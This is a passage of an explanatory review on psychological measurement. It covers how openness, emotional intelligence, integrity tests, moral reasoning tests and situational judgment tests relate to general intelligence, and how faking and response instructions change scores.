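A second large meta-analysis, *Personality and Intelligence: A Meta-Analysis* (2022) by Jeromy Anglim and colleagues, pooled data from 162,636 people and found similar results. The largest correlations with general ability were for openness (.20) and neuroticism (−.09). The small correlation for neuroticism may partly reflect anxious people scoring below their actual ability on tests. In Stanek and Ones's data, test anxiety correlated −.20 with g.

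The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams presents both meta-analyses as a challenge to the view that intelligence and personality are largely independent. The evidence supports that view well for broad traits other than openness. The evidence against it comes mostly from narrower traits, some of which have much higher correlations in Stanek and Ones's data. Industriousness, a part of conscientiousness, correlates .32 with g, and compassion, a part of agreeableness, correlates .26.

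These two figures are less certain than the sample sizes suggest. The average for compassion covers 357,568 people but only 17 samples, and most of the people probably come from Project Talent, a study of American high school students that began in 1960. In *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, Stanek and Ones report that most of their results changed little without Project Talent, but the ones that did change tended to weaken. Compassion also correlated −.07 with fluid intelligence across 42 samples totaling 41,967 people, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of .26 with g.

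A near-zero correlation for a broad trait can also hide larger correlations for the narrow traits within it, which cancel out. Rammstedt, Lechner and Danner (2018), in *Relationships between Personality and Cognitive Ability*, gave 365 German adults a Big Five questionnaire, a six-item reasoning test and a twelve-item general knowledge test. Conscientiousness as a whole had no significant relation to knowledge. But with the other narrow traits held constant, people who described themselves as more responsible knew more (a standardized regression coefficient of .31), and people who described themselves as more productive knew less (−.20). A conscientiousness questionnaire with many items about responsibility and few about productivity could therefore correlate with knowledge.

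### Why openness is the exception

Psychologists divide each of the Big Five into narrower traits called facets. Those of openness differ a great deal in how closely they are related to g:

| Facet of openness | People | Correlation with g |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in ideas | 27,990 | .40 |
| Need for cognition (enjoyment of thinking) | 9,476 | .28 |
| Curiosity | 9,400 | .17 |
| Fantasy | 6,359 | .08 |
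| Interest in art and beauty | 13,060 | .06 |
| Variety seeking | 26,897 | .04 |

The explanation for this pattern has to involve the content of the items, because the questionnaire format cannot account for it. People read and answer items about fantasy or sociability in the same way as items about ideas. If the format made scores depend on ability, the correlations with ability should be higher for fantasy and sociability too.

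Kyllonen and Kell argue that many of these items in effect ask people how intelligent they are. When they put "I" in front of phrases from the American Psychological Association's definition of intelligence, such as "understand complex ideas", the results look very much like items from an openness questionnaire. On this view, the correlation between openness and ability tests is evidence of convergent validity, since both measure intelligence. Researchers who want to measure openness separately from ability would consider the same correlation a sign of contamination.

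According to investment theory, the correlation between openness and ability is real because curious people use their reasoning ability to acquire more knowledge. If so, openness should be more closely related to what people know than to how well they reason about new problems. Rammstedt and colleagues found this pattern for openness as a whole, with coefficients of .36 for knowledge and .15 for reasoning.

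Their results for the facets fit the theory less well. Intellectual curiosity predicted reasoning (.23) but not knowledge (.07), the opposite of what the theory would suggest. Interest in art and beauty predicted knowledge (.31) but not reasoning (−.01), perhaps because the knowledge test included questions about the humanities. The study gave two short tests to 365 people, so these differences may not replicate. Stanek and Ones's averages are also inconclusive. Openness correlated only .09 with measures of fluid intelligence in general, but .20 with inductive reasoning and .31 with sequential reasoning, which are both kinds of fluid intelligence.

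Both explanations are probably partly right, and the wording of an item affects which one applies. "I enjoy thinking about difficult problems" describes a preference that may lead people to learn more, while "I understand difficult problems quickly" describes an ability, even if it appears in a personality questionnaire. A correlation measured at one time cannot separate the two effects. Following people for years would be more informative, because it could show whether curious people gain more knowledge than others who started with the same ability.

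A test builder who only wants a low correlation with g could drop the items about ideas. The remaining items would measure fantasy, variety seeking and an interest in art, which is a much narrower trait than openness.

### Self-reported emotional intelligence

Questionnaires can similarly measure emotional intelligence in a way that depends less on g. Some ask people how good they are at perceiving, understanding and managing emotions, instead of having them solve problems about emotions. Others measure "mixed" emotional intelligence, which adds traits such as optimism, assertiveness and confidence. Scores on these questionnaires usually have low correlations with g, around .1 or less.

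Questionnaires and ability tests share the name "emotional intelligence" but give different results. Joseph and Newman report that women score about half a standard deviation higher than men on ability tests of emotional intelligence, while the difference on questionnaires is almost exactly zero. They call the shared name a case of the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two things are the same because they have the same name. They had earlier described mixed emotional intelligence as a "grab bag of everything that is not cognitive ability", and most of its items would fit in a Big Five questionnaire.

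Questionnaires measuring mixed emotional intelligence nevertheless seemed to predict job performance remarkably well. In Joseph and Newman's 2010 meta-analysis, the corrected correlation was .47, and the questionnaires explained an extra 14.2 percent of the variance in performance beyond the Big Five and g. O'Boyle and colleagues found an extra 6.8 percent. Ability tests of emotional intelligence had added almost nothing. On these figures alone, questionnaires looked like the better measure, because they depended less on g and were much more useful to employers.

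Joseph, Jin, Newman and O'Boyle were suspicious of this result, because there had been few studies and it wasn't clear what the questionnaires measured. In *Why does self-reported emotional intelligence predict job performance?* (2015), they proposed that test developers had taken items from several well-known areas of psychology and pooled them under a new name. They tested this by combining meta-analytic correlations between mixed emotional intelligence, job performance and seven other measures:

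- conscientiousness
- emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism)
- extraversion
- general mental ability
- emotional intelligence as measured by ability tests
- self-efficacy, the belief that one can accomplish what one sets out to do
- people's ratings of their own job performance

They first used the seven measures together to predict mixed emotional intelligence scores. The multiple correlation, which is the correlation between predicted and actual scores, was .79. The seven measures therefore accounted for about 62 percent of the variance in what was supposed to be a separate attribute.

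Next they updated the correlation with job performance, counting only supervisors' ratings, and it fell from .47 to .29. A test with a correlation of .29 explains about 8 percent of the variance in performance by itself, so the earlier gain of 14.2 percent was no longer plausible.

Finally, they predicted supervisors' ratings from mixed emotional intelligence and the seven other measures together. The coefficient for mixed emotional intelligence was −.02. If two employees had the same scores on the other seven measures, but one scored a standard deviation higher on emotional intelligence, that employee would be expected to perform 0.02 of a standard deviation worse, which is effectively no difference. So the 38 percent of the variance in emotional intelligence that the other measures did not account for did not help predict performance.

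The earlier meta-analyses had controlled for the Big Five and g but not for self-efficacy or self-rated performance. These two variables probably accounted for much of the apparent contribution of emotional intelligence. People who are confident in their abilities and think they do their jobs well tend to agree with flattering statements about their emotional skills, and their supervisors often rate them highly too.

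Seven controls are arguably too many. One is an ability test of emotional intelligence, so the analysis removes any real emotional skill that the questionnaires share with that test. Another is self-rated performance, which is a strict control when the outcome is another rating of the same performance. The −.02 therefore doesn't show that emotional skill is useless at work, or that an employer with no other test would learn nothing from a questionnaire with a correlation of .29. But developers were selling these questionnaires as measures of a new attribute, so it is fair to ask what they add to measures psychologists already had.

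Exaggerated claims about emotional intelligence appear in research reviews as well as popular books. Davis and Mahoney (2026) examined the language of published reviews and concluded that hype may hide unresolved problems with the concept and the evidence.

Joseph and her coauthors' result also shows why a low correlation with g is weak evidence that a test measures something new. A questionnaire about tidiness would pass the same check, since orderliness correlates only −.06 with g in Stanek and Ones's data, but the questionnaire would mostly duplicate existing measures of conscientiousness. To establish discriminant validity, a test builder has to compare a new test with measures of every established trait it might duplicate. For questionnaires about emotional skill, the comparison with g was the easiest to pass, and the comparisons with personality and self-confidence were the most important.

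## Integrity tests and tests of moral reasoning

Integrity tests are questionnaires that employers give to job applicants to predict theft, absenteeism and other misconduct at work. They spread in the United States after a 1988 law barred most private employers from giving applicants lie detector tests. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), a report to the US Congress, estimated that 5,000 to 6,000 businesses were using them. Scores on these tests are largely independent of general mental ability, but psychologists still disagree about how well they predict what employees do. Tests of moral reasoning, which score how people think about moral problems, have been harder to separate from ability.

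### Overt and personality-based tests

Overt integrity tests ask directly about dishonesty. One of the oldest, the Stanton Survey, has 83 yes/no and multiple-choice questions. *Integrity Tests and Morality* (Connelly, Lilienfeld and Schmeelk, 2006) reports that these questions cover the applicant's own history of dishonest behavior, attitudes toward theft, and guesses about how common theft is. A test like this might ask whether a cashier who borrows five dollars from the till should be fired, or what share of employees steal from their employers. Test builders assume that people who steal tend to excuse theft and believe that everyone does it.

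Personality-based tests hide their purpose. QIC-WD's *Integrity Tests*, a guide for child welfare agencies, gives two sample items. One is "You work hard and steady at whatever you undertake", and the other asks whether applicants see themselves as more sensible than adventurous. The Personnel Reaction Blank, a test of this kind, has people mark whether they would like, dislike or feel indifferent about each of 30 jobs, and then answer 60 true/false questions that do not mention misconduct at work. These tests are meant to predict theft and other behavior, including lateness, drug use and violence.

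Publishers have claimed that their personality-based integrity tests measure many attributes, including responsibility, hostility, work ethic and energy level. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1992), in *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*, suspected that most of these tests measure a single trait, conscientiousness, focusing on its negative end, which includes carelessness and rule-breaking.

The two kinds of test overlap only partly. Connelly and colleagues gave three integrity tests to 125 American psychology students. The two overt tests correlated .74 with each other but only .35 to .48 with the Personnel Reaction Blank, ignoring signs (a high score on the Stanton Survey means dishonesty). An applicant who scores as honest on one kind of test can therefore score as somewhat less honest on the other.

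### Independence from ability

In a 1993 doctoral dissertation at the University of Iowa, Deniz Ones found that integrity test scores were essentially uncorrelated with general mental ability. This is unsurprising if integrity tests mostly measure conscientiousness, because Ones's later meta-analysis with Stanek found a correlation of only .01 between conscientiousness and ability. The questions are also easy to understand, and test-takers don't need high ability to know that employers disapprove of stealing.

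Connelly and colleagues' students also took a vocabulary test. Students with larger vocabularies scored slightly worse on all the integrity scales, with correlations between .11 and .18 in size. None of these was statistically significant, and with 125 students the margin of error is about ±.17. The results fit a true correlation of zero, or slightly below zero, much better than the idea that intelligent people get higher integrity scores.

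Independence made the tests attractive to employers who already tested for ability. When two predictors are uncorrelated, the shares of variance they explain simply add up:

R² = r(ability)² + r(integrity)²

R is the correlation between job performance and the best weighted combination of ability and integrity scores. In the 1990s, the standard estimates of each test's correlation with performance were .51 for ability and .41 for integrity. Ability then explains 26 percent of the variance in performance, integrity explains another 17 percent, and R is .65. If the two tests had correlated .50, the integrity test would have added only 3 percentage points, and R would have been .54.

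Employers also had a legal reason to be interested in integrity tests. Average scores on ability tests differ between racial groups, so using them to choose applicants can lower the hiring rate for some groups. Integrity scores differ only slightly by race or sex.

### The dispute over job performance

The .41 comes from *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993). It is the estimated correlation between integrity test scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance, after statistical corrections. Earlier meta-analyses had each covered a single integrity test. Ones and her coauthors contacted the publishers of all 43 tests that a recent review had listed as in use in the United States, and asked for unpublished results as well. They ended up with 665 validity coefficients covering 576,460 data points. The tests also predicted misconduct,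 and predicted disruptive behavior in general better than theft alone.

Much of this evidence came from companies that sold the tests. In *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) reviewed the evidence again under stricter rules, accepting only studies that met professional standards for test validation and related individuals' integrity scores to their work behavior. This left 104 studies, about half of them by test publishers. The corrections below are for measurement error in the outcome.

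| Outcome | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct at work | .26 | .32 |
| Performance in training | .13 | .16 |
| Job performance | .12 | .15 |
| Leaving the job | .07 | .09 |

A correlation of .15 with job performance explains about 2 percent of the variance in performance, compared with 17 percent for a correlation of .41. The corrected correlation with job performance was also higher in test publishers' studies (.27) than in other studies (.12).

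Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012) replied for the publishers in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*. They welcomed the finding on misconduct, which is what the tests were for, and thought Van Iddekinge and colleagues had given it too little weight. They objected to the suggestion that publishers produce biased research, and alleged coding errors. They also complained that the meta-analysis's rules excluded whole types of evidence, such as comparisons between contrasting groups and records of how a company's losses changed after it began testing.

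That last complaint is weak, because Ones and colleagues had already written in their 1992 report that comparing criminals with other people, or tracking a company's losses, is not convincing evidence by itself that a test works for selecting employees. Prisoners and shop assistants differ in many ways, and a company that starts testing applicants may install cameras in the same month.

In *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012) made the more serious charges that the new meta-analysis covered only part of the available data and that some of the scales it counted as integrity tests were not integrity tests. Including unrelated scales could lower the average. They also argued that a gap between publishers' and other researchers' results does not prove bias. Publishers might tend to study their tests in the jobs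 they designed them for.

In *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012), Van Iddekinge and colleagues then re-examined the studies behind the 1993 result and reported that only about 30 percent of those they could obtain met their standards. Some types of study they had excluded gave suspiciously high figures, with corrected correlations of up to .80 in studies that used lie detector results. They also maintained that the choices their critics disputed made little or no difference to the conclusions.

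Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, compared the two meta-analyses on the most relevant studies, in which applicants took the test before being hired and someone else later reported on their behavior. They concluded that the rules for excluding studies, the statistical corrections, and chance were each unlikely to explain the difference in results. Sackett and Schmitt could not identify the cause because neither team had published a full list of the figures it used.

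Rough arithmetic suggests that the correction for unreliable supervisors' ratings explains little of the gap between .15 and .41. If the ratings have a reliability of .52, as is commonly assumed, Van Iddekinge and colleagues' observed .12 becomes .17 instead of .15, still far below .41. Publisher bias can't fully explain the gap either, because even the publishers' studies in the 2012 analysis averaged only .27. The .41 looks too high, but nobody has shown exactly why.

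### Why self-reported misconduct gives higher figures

For misconduct, the result depends heavily on who does the reporting. Van Iddekinge and colleagues' corrected correlations were:

- .42 when employees reported their own misconduct
- .15 when the information came from employers' records
- .11 when other people, such as supervisors, reported it

The first figure is inflated partly because the test and the outcome can contain nearly the same questions. Some overt tests ask applicants whether they have stolen. Ones and colleagues noted in 1992 that researchers in other studies leave such admissions out of the test and use them as the outcome. An employee who says on the test that taking small items is acceptable, and later admits to having taken some, has given the researcher much the same information both times.

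The other part of the problem is that people differ in how willing they are to admit wrongdoing, so a frank person will look worse on both questionnaires than a secretive one. Suppose this willingness has a correlation of .50 in size with both the integrity score and self-reported misconduct. That alone would produce a correlation of .25 in size between the two (.50 × .50), even if neither had anything to do with actual theft. Adding .25 to the .15 for employers' records gives .40, close to the reported .42. The .50s are invented, but correlations of that moderate size would be enough to account for the gap.

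The same problem affects the research on drugs and alcohol. *Validity of Integrity Tests for Predicting Drug and Alcohol Abuse*, by Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones, reports correlations of .34 to .51 between integrity scores and admitted abuse among students and employees. In every study, people took the test and made the admissions at about the same time, so how candid they felt that day could affect both.

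However, employers' records have the opposite fault, since most thieves are never caught. Suppose 30 percent of employees steal and the employer catches a random tenth of them. A test that correlated .50 with actual theft would then correlate only .13 with recorded theft, because 27 percent of all employees would be thieves recorded as honest. Supervisors and coworkers miss a good deal too. So the low figures of .11 and .15 don't show that integrity tests hardly work.

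Ones and colleagues had expected higher correlations with self-reports for this reason, and acknowledged that they could not tell how much undetected theft lowered the correlations with records. They also pointed out that people who hide their misconduct might weaken the correlations with self-reports, which is possible if they hide it on only one of the two questionnaires. The true correlation with misconduct probably lies between .15 and .42. Narrowing that range would require a measure of misconduct that doesn't depend on people confessing or getting caught, such as covert counts of the cash in every till.

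### The falling estimates for ability

Meanwhile, psychologists lowered their estimate of how well ability itself predicts job performance. The .51 came from a well-known 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In 2022 Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang, Christopher Berry and Filip Lievens argued that a standard correction had inflated this figure and many others. They put the correlation for ability at .31.

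The correction deals with restriction of range. An employer who hires only high scorers never sees how low scorers would have performed. Scores among the people hired are therefore less spread out than among applicants, which weakens the correlation with performance. Psychologists reverse this with a formula, in which u is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among those hired:

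r(corrected) = u × r / √(1 + (u² − 1) × r²)

If the observed correlation is .30 and applicants' scores are 1.5 times as spread out, the corrected correlation is .43. If they are only 1.05 times as spread out, it is .31.

Patrick Gavan O'Shea and Adrienne Fox Luscombe, writing for the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), explain that earlier meta-analyses wrongly applied the value of u from predictive studies to concurrent ones. In a predictive study, the employer tests applicants, hires some of them partly on their scores, and later measures their performance. In a concurrent study, researchers test people who already have the job. Nobody selected those employees on this test, so the range of their scores may be restricted very little. In the example above, the mistaken correction would raise a correlation of about .31 to .43. Sackett and colleagues recommend making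 no correction when there is no credible estimate of u.

After the change, structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, became the best predictor, at .42. Sackett and colleagues estimated .31 for both integrity tests and ability tests. When Sackett and another group later pooled only studies from this century, the estimate for ability fell again, to .22.

Lower estimates reduce what an employer gains from either test, but the independence of the two still helps. The table shows the combined correlation with job performance if ability and integrity are uncorrelated:

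| Estimates used | Ability | Integrity | Combined | Variance added by integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard figures in the 1990s | .51 | .41 | .65 | 17% |
| Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | .31 | .31 | .44 | 10% |
| Lowest figures (non-publishers' studies for integrity) | .22 | .12 | .25 | 1% |

The rows mix figures with different corrections, so the combined correlations are only approximate. Even so, the 1 percent in the last row is more than the 0.2 to 0.4 percent that ability-scored emotional intelligence added in the meta-analyses of job performance. Those analyses also controlled for personality, and controlling for it here would shrink the contribution of integrity tests too, because they overlap so much with conscientiousness.

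### The Defining Issues Test

Tests of moral reasoning score the quality of a judgment, which makes them closer to emotional intelligence tests with right and wrong answers. The best known is the Defining Issues Test (DIT), which the American psychologist James Rest developed in the 1970s from Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. Kohlberg held that people's moral thinking advances through six stages. He determined a person's stage by interviewing them about dilemmas and analyzing the reasons they gave. Rest turned this into a multiple-choice test, which Kohlberg considered "quick and dirty".

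The DIT has six stories. In the most famous, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife's life. The test taker rates twelve considerations for each story and ranks the most important. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, sort the ways of thinking behind them into three types:

- Personal interests: what the people in the story stand to gain or lose, such as Heinz's love for his wife.
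- Maintaining norms: the need to uphold laws and the established order.
- Postconventional thinking: ideals for organizing society that its members could share and that are open to debate.

The usual score, the P score, is the percentage of the ranking that goes to postconventional considerations. It does not depend on whether the test taker thinks Heinz should steal the drug.

The test's format gives verbal ability an obvious way to affect the score. The considerations are deliberately written as fragments of arguments, phrased as questions, and the reader has to fill in the rest. Rest and colleagues say that people give low ratings to items that make no sense to them. The postconventional items are the most abstract, so a poor reader may rank them low without disagreeing with them. The test requires the reading level of a 12-year-old, but someone who can read the words may still not follow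 the argument.

Kohlberg's interviews required people to construct a moral argument aloud, and very few reached the highest stages. Multiple choice removes that demand on verbal skill, because people only have to recognize a good argument, which is easier than producing one. Rest and colleagues report that postconventional thinking turns up more often on the DIT than in the interviews.

Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal Ability?*, tested the overlap in two studies of adolescents in the top 0.5 percent of intellectual ability. They scored higher on the DIT than both other people their age and college freshmen four to five years older. Their advantage appeared to come from verbal ability and not from the other psychological variables measured. The researchers could not confirm that the DIT measures anything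 distinct from verbal ability, and advised anyone studying moral reasoning to include a verbal test.

Defenders of the DIT can accept most of this, because their theory treats moral judgment as a product of cognitive development. It predicts that bright teenagers will reach the later ways of thinking sooner. Gifted adolescents could score high because they reason better about morality or simply because they are better at reading moral arguments. Such an extreme sample is also a poor guide to how closely intelligence and moral judgment are related among ordinary adults. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a review of research going back to 1941, finds that many studies in this area have had problems with how they chose participants and assessed intelligence.

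The more useful test is whether DIT scores predict anything once verbal ability is held constant. *Does Moral Judgment Reduce to Political Attitude or Verbal Ability?* (Thoma, Narvaez, Rest and colleagues, 1999) argues that, even after accounting for verbal ability and political attitude, DIT scores predict outcomes that the theory says moral judgment should affect, such as how much people gain from courses in moral education. This is the right kind of evidence for discriminant validity, but it came from the test's own developers, and if the verbal test was weak, controlling for it would not remove all the influence of verbal ability.

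Among Connelly and colleagues' students, the DIT correlated only .12 with vocabulary, but the study could easily have missed a larger correlation. The vocabulary test had a reliability of only .60, and all the students attended the same college, so they probably differed less in verbal ability than the general population does. The study excluded another 26 students who failed the DIT's consistency check, and they may have included some of the weaker readers. With the 99 who remained, a correlation of .12 is compatible with true values from about −.08 to .31.

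### Moral reasoning and honest behavior

Scores on integrity tests and the DIT hardly agreed, though they should if both measured how moral a person is. People with better moral reasoning tended to score as more honest on the Stanton Survey, but the correlation was only .20 in size and barely significant (p = .049). The correlations with the other integrity scales were between .03 and .14, and none were significant. Holding vocabulary constant made little difference, so verbal ability was not masking a stronger relationship.

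Integrity scores were much more closely related to psychopathic traits, such as manipulating others and blaming them for one's own mistakes. Students with more of these traits overall had lower integrity scores, with correlations of .39 to .49 in size. Connelly and colleagues suggest that integrity tests reflect moral behavior more than moral reasoning, and that people with low integrity scores may be just as able as others to think in complex ways about moral problems.

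The conclusion is plausible, but the study didn't observe any behavior. The students reported both their psychopathic traits and their dishonesty by questionnaire, so frankness could have raised these correlations, just as it raises the correlations between integrity tests and admitted theft. Frank people can't admit to more on the DIT, because it has no questions about what they have done.

Rest and colleagues' account of the DIT offers another reason for the weak agreement. They say the test is most useful for "macromorality" (questions about laws, rights and institutions) and less useful for the everyday matters of loyalty, courtesy and reliability that decide whether others think of someone as a good person. Whether a cashier steals is closer to the everyday kind. A person can have sophisticated views on when it is right to break the law and still take money from the till. This is a reason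 for caution in using any test that scores moral judgments, including ethics benchmarks for AI models, to predict how the test taker will behave.

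## How format, instructions and motive change the share of ability in a score

Tests of emotional intelligence, personality and integrity differ in content as well as format, so comparing them shows only roughly how much format matters. Better evidence comes from researchers who presented the same content in different ways, and from comparisons between job applicants and people with nothing to gain from a good score.

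### Situational judgment tests

A situational judgment test describes a problem at work and usually offers four or five responses. According to *Situational judgement tests for selection* (Corstjens, Lievens and Krumm, 2017), developers typically ask employees or supervisors to recall times when someone handled a situation especially well or badly, then turn these incidents into short descriptions. Other people who know the job suggest responses, and experts judge how effective each response would be.

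In an item from a similar test for managers, the sales director of a research firm learns that clients throw away or rewrite its reports. The test taker rates several pieces of advice for the firm's writers, such as making the main points clear to readers who skim, or avoiding charts because they oversimplify.

Developers can ask about the same responses with a "knowledge" instruction (what should a person do?) or a "behavioral tendency" instruction (what would you do?). The first makes the item a test of maximal performance, while the second is an attempt to measure typical performance.

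In 2007 Michael McDaniel and colleagues pooled the research on these tests, including job performance data on more than 24,000 people. Corstjens and colleagues report the following average correlations:

| Correlation with | "What should one do?" | "What would you do?" |
|---|---|---|
| General mental ability | .35 | .19 |
| Agreeableness | .19 | .37 |
| Conscientiousness | .24 | .34 |
| Emotional stability | .12 | .35 |

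Ability explains about 12 percent of the variance in scores when test takers are asked what they should do, and about 4 percent when they are asked what they would do. Personality makes up some of the difference. Someone may know that it is best to politely refuse an unreasonable customer, but still admit that they would give in.

Even judgments of what one should do depend partly on personality. Motowidlo and colleagues attribute this to people's general beliefs about what works. Agreeable people tend to think agreeable responses are more effective, so they rate them higher.

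The instruction made little difference to how well the tests predicted job performance, and the average correlation was .26. But for an employer who already tested for ability, the tests explained another 3 percent of the variance in performance with the "should" instruction and 5 percent with the "would" instruction, because the "would" scores overlapped less with ability scores. If the employer also had Big Five scores, the tests added only 1 to 2 percent.

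Reducing the share of ability in a score also tends to reduce differences between racial groups. The average scores of white and Black job applicants differed by .63 standard deviations on situational judgment tests that mostly reflected ability, and by .21 on tests that mostly reflected interpersonal skills.

The tests in McDaniel and colleagues' meta-analysis differed in content as well as instructions. If developers who ask what people should do also tend to write harder problems, the problems could explain part of the difference in how much the scores reflect ability. Many of the people in this research had no reason to hide what they would really do.

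### The same test when a place at medical college is at stake

Lievens, Sackett and Buyse (2009), in *The effects of response instructions on situational judgment test performance and validity*, dealt with both problems by randomly assigning 2,184 candidates for medical college to one instruction or the other and giving both groups the same situations and response options.

The two groups had nearly the same average score, unlike in earlier low-stakes research. Candidates presumably realized that they could be rejected for admitting to a poor response, so many in the "would" group probably chose the response they thought was best. Even so, scores correlated more strongly with ability in the "should" group. The test had the same criterion validity in both groups.

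Oddly, the two groups' scores still differed in how much they depended on ability, even though their averages no longer differed. If everyone in the "would" group had looked for the best answer, the two groups would in effect have taken the same test. Perhaps a minority answered honestly, and their answers depended less on ability but were good enough to leave the average almost unchanged.

*Effects of response instructions on situational judgment test performance in operational selection* (2021) also found that "should" and "would" instructions gave more similar scores when the stakes were high. It compared 275 applicants to residency programs with 946 medical residents, who had nothing at stake. The applicants scored higher even though the residents were already doing the job, so motive is a more likely explanation than knowledge.

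Nguyen, Biderman and McDaniel (2005) measured the effect of faking more directly in *Effects of Response Instructions on Faking a Situational Judgment Test*, by having 203 people answer once honestly and once to look good. Faking raised "would" scores by .34 standard deviations when people answered honestly first, but by only .15 when they faked first.

Corstjens and colleagues conclude that tests with "should" instructions are harder to fake. This makes sense, since an honest person who tries to name the best response is doing what a faker would do. A handful of studies suggest that tests with higher g loadings are also harder to fake. This leaves developers with an awkward choice, because the questions that are hardest to fake also depend most on ability.

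Applicants can sometimes learn the best responses from coaching instead of working them out themselves. In one high-stakes setting, coaching raised scores on a situational judgment test by about half a standard deviation.

### Written and video versions

Written situations require reading and usually leave out tone of voice and facial expression. *Video-Based Versus Written Situational Judgment Tests* (Lievens and Sackett, 2006) compared video and written versions of a test in an admission exam for medical and dental studies. In 2000, 1,159 students watched scenes about dealing with people. Each video froze at an important moment, and students had 25 seconds to choose a response. In 2003, another 1,750 students took the same 30-question test in writing. The words were the same, but the written version did not describe anyone's voice or body language.

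The researchers then looked at how the students who were admitted did in courses on interpersonal skills:

| | Video | Written |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the exam's cognitive tests | .11 | .18 |
| Correlation with scores in interpersonal courses | .34 | .08 |
| Variance in those scores explained beyond the cognitive tests | 11% | no significant gain |

The video version's smaller share of ability explains almost none of its advantage in predicting interpersonal skills. The cognitive tests shared about 1 percent of their variance with the video scores and 3 percent with the written scores. Even if the extra 2 percent were useless for predicting interpersonal skills, removing it from the written scores would raise their correlation of .08 with those skills by only about .001. The video version must have measured something that the written one missed, most likely how well students read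 people's voices and expressions.

The students were not randomly assigned to a format, and the two groups took the exam three years apart. But the groups had almost the same average score, and Lievens and Sackett kept the verbal content constant. Corstjens and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that also found an advantage for video, though a smaller one. Video tests had a corrected correlation of .36 with interpersonal skills, compared with .25 for paper tests.

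Multiple choice also makes a test artificial, because a police officer facing an angry driver has to come up with a reply. In a 2015 study of police officers, Lievens, De Corte and Westerveld compared two multimedia tests without multiple choice, one with written responses and one with responses spoken to a webcam. The webcam responses explained an additional 2.8 to 8.3 percent of the variance in job performance. Corstjens and colleagues add that webcam tests tend to depend less on ability.

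### How faking lets ability into a personality score

Answering a personality questionnaire honestly takes little reasoning, but faking one well takes more. Suppose an applicant for an aircraft inspection job reads the statement "I like trying new ways of doing things". To fake a good answer, the applicant has to notice that the statement is about something the employer may care about, and then work out whether this employer wants inventive people or people who follow procedures. If the applicant decides it's people who follow procedures, they also have to remember to agree with "I prefer a fixed routine" forty items later.

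Klehe, Kleinmann and colleagues (2012), in *Responding to personality tests in a selection context*, suggest that applicants form a picture of the ideal employee and compare each item with it. They need not do this deliberately, since they may imagine themselves succeeding in the job and then more easily remember times when they behaved that way.

How well people can fake depends on how much they know about the role. In a 1975 laboratory experiment by Kroger and Turnbull, participants could reproduce the personality profile of a familiar social role but did worse with a more ambiguous one. Their profiles of the ambiguous role became considerably more accurate once the experimenters told them more about it.

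Faking also changes how answers correlate with one another. When people fill in a Big Five questionnaire for research, five factors account for their answers reasonably well. In 1993 Schmit and Ryan found a sixth factor among job applicants, which they called the ideal-employee factor. Items about being hardworking, courteous, organized and self-reliant all loaded on it, although they belong to different traits.

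If more able people fake better, personality scores should correlate more with ability among applicants than among people with no reason to impress anyone. Schilling, Becker and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The relationship between cognitive ability and personality scores*, a meta-analysis of 66 studies with 46,265 participants. Studies had measured faking in too many different ways to pool the results directly, so Schilling and colleagues compared the correlations between personality and ability instead. The figures below are corrected for measurement error and restricted range.

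| Trait | No selection | All selection settings | Real applicants | People acting as applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .00 | .13 | .08 | .25 |
| Emotional stability | .04 | .18 | .15 | .21 |
| Extraversion | .00 | .12 | .09 | .19 |
| Agreeableness | .06 | .11 | .08 | .16 |
| Openness | .16 | .26 | .21 | .35 |

All five correlations are higher in selection settings, as the theory predicts. But the increase is much smaller for real applicants than for people in the laboratory. Ability explains about 6 percent of the variance in conscientiousness scores when researchers tell people to act like applicants, and less than 1 percent among real applicants. For agreeableness and openness, the difference between real applicants and people outside selection is within the margin of error.

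Schilling and colleagues had expected the laboratory effect to be larger. When everyone is told to fake, differences in their scores depend mostly on how well they can do it. Real applicants also differ in how much they want the job and how they feel about lying, so ability matters less. The laboratory figures therefore better show how much ability could affect a personality score than how much it usually does.

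The result for real applicants doesn't depend on a few unusual samples. Schilling and colleagues left out seven samples totaling more than two million people because these would have outweighed the rest. Including them changes the correlation for conscientiousness only from .084 to .079.

The correlation with ability varies a good deal between selection settings, though. For conscientiousness, Schilling and colleagues estimate that 80 percent of the true correlations lie between −.05 and .31, so ability explains almost none of the variance in scores in some settings and nearly a tenth in others.

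Faking may not fully explain the higher correlations. The correlation between emotional stability and ability rises the most among real applicants, and nerves could be part of the reason. An anxious applicant may do badly on an ability test that counts towards a job and also truthfully report being anxious. The selection and non-selection figures also mostly come from different people, who may differ in other ways.

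Emotional stability correlated .18 with nonverbal ability tests but only .04 with verbal ones, and conscientiousness correlated .09 with nonverbal tests and −.05 with verbal ones. Schilling and colleagues had expected verbal ability to matter more, because good fakers need to understand exactly what an item implies. So if able applicants do fake better, it is probably not mainly because they are better readers.

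### Working out what the employer is assessing

A more specific skill may explain faking better than general ability does. Martin Kleinmann and other psychologists study the "ability to identify criteria", which is how accurately candidates can tell what a selection procedure is assessing. Researchers usually measure it by asking candidates what they thought each part of the procedure assessed and comparing their guesses with the correct answers.

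According to Klehe and colleagues, candidates usually identify only a third to a half of the requirements in structured interviews, integrity tests and assessment centers, where they do exercises that imitate the job. Some people are consistently better than others at identifying these requirements, and they tend to get higher scores.

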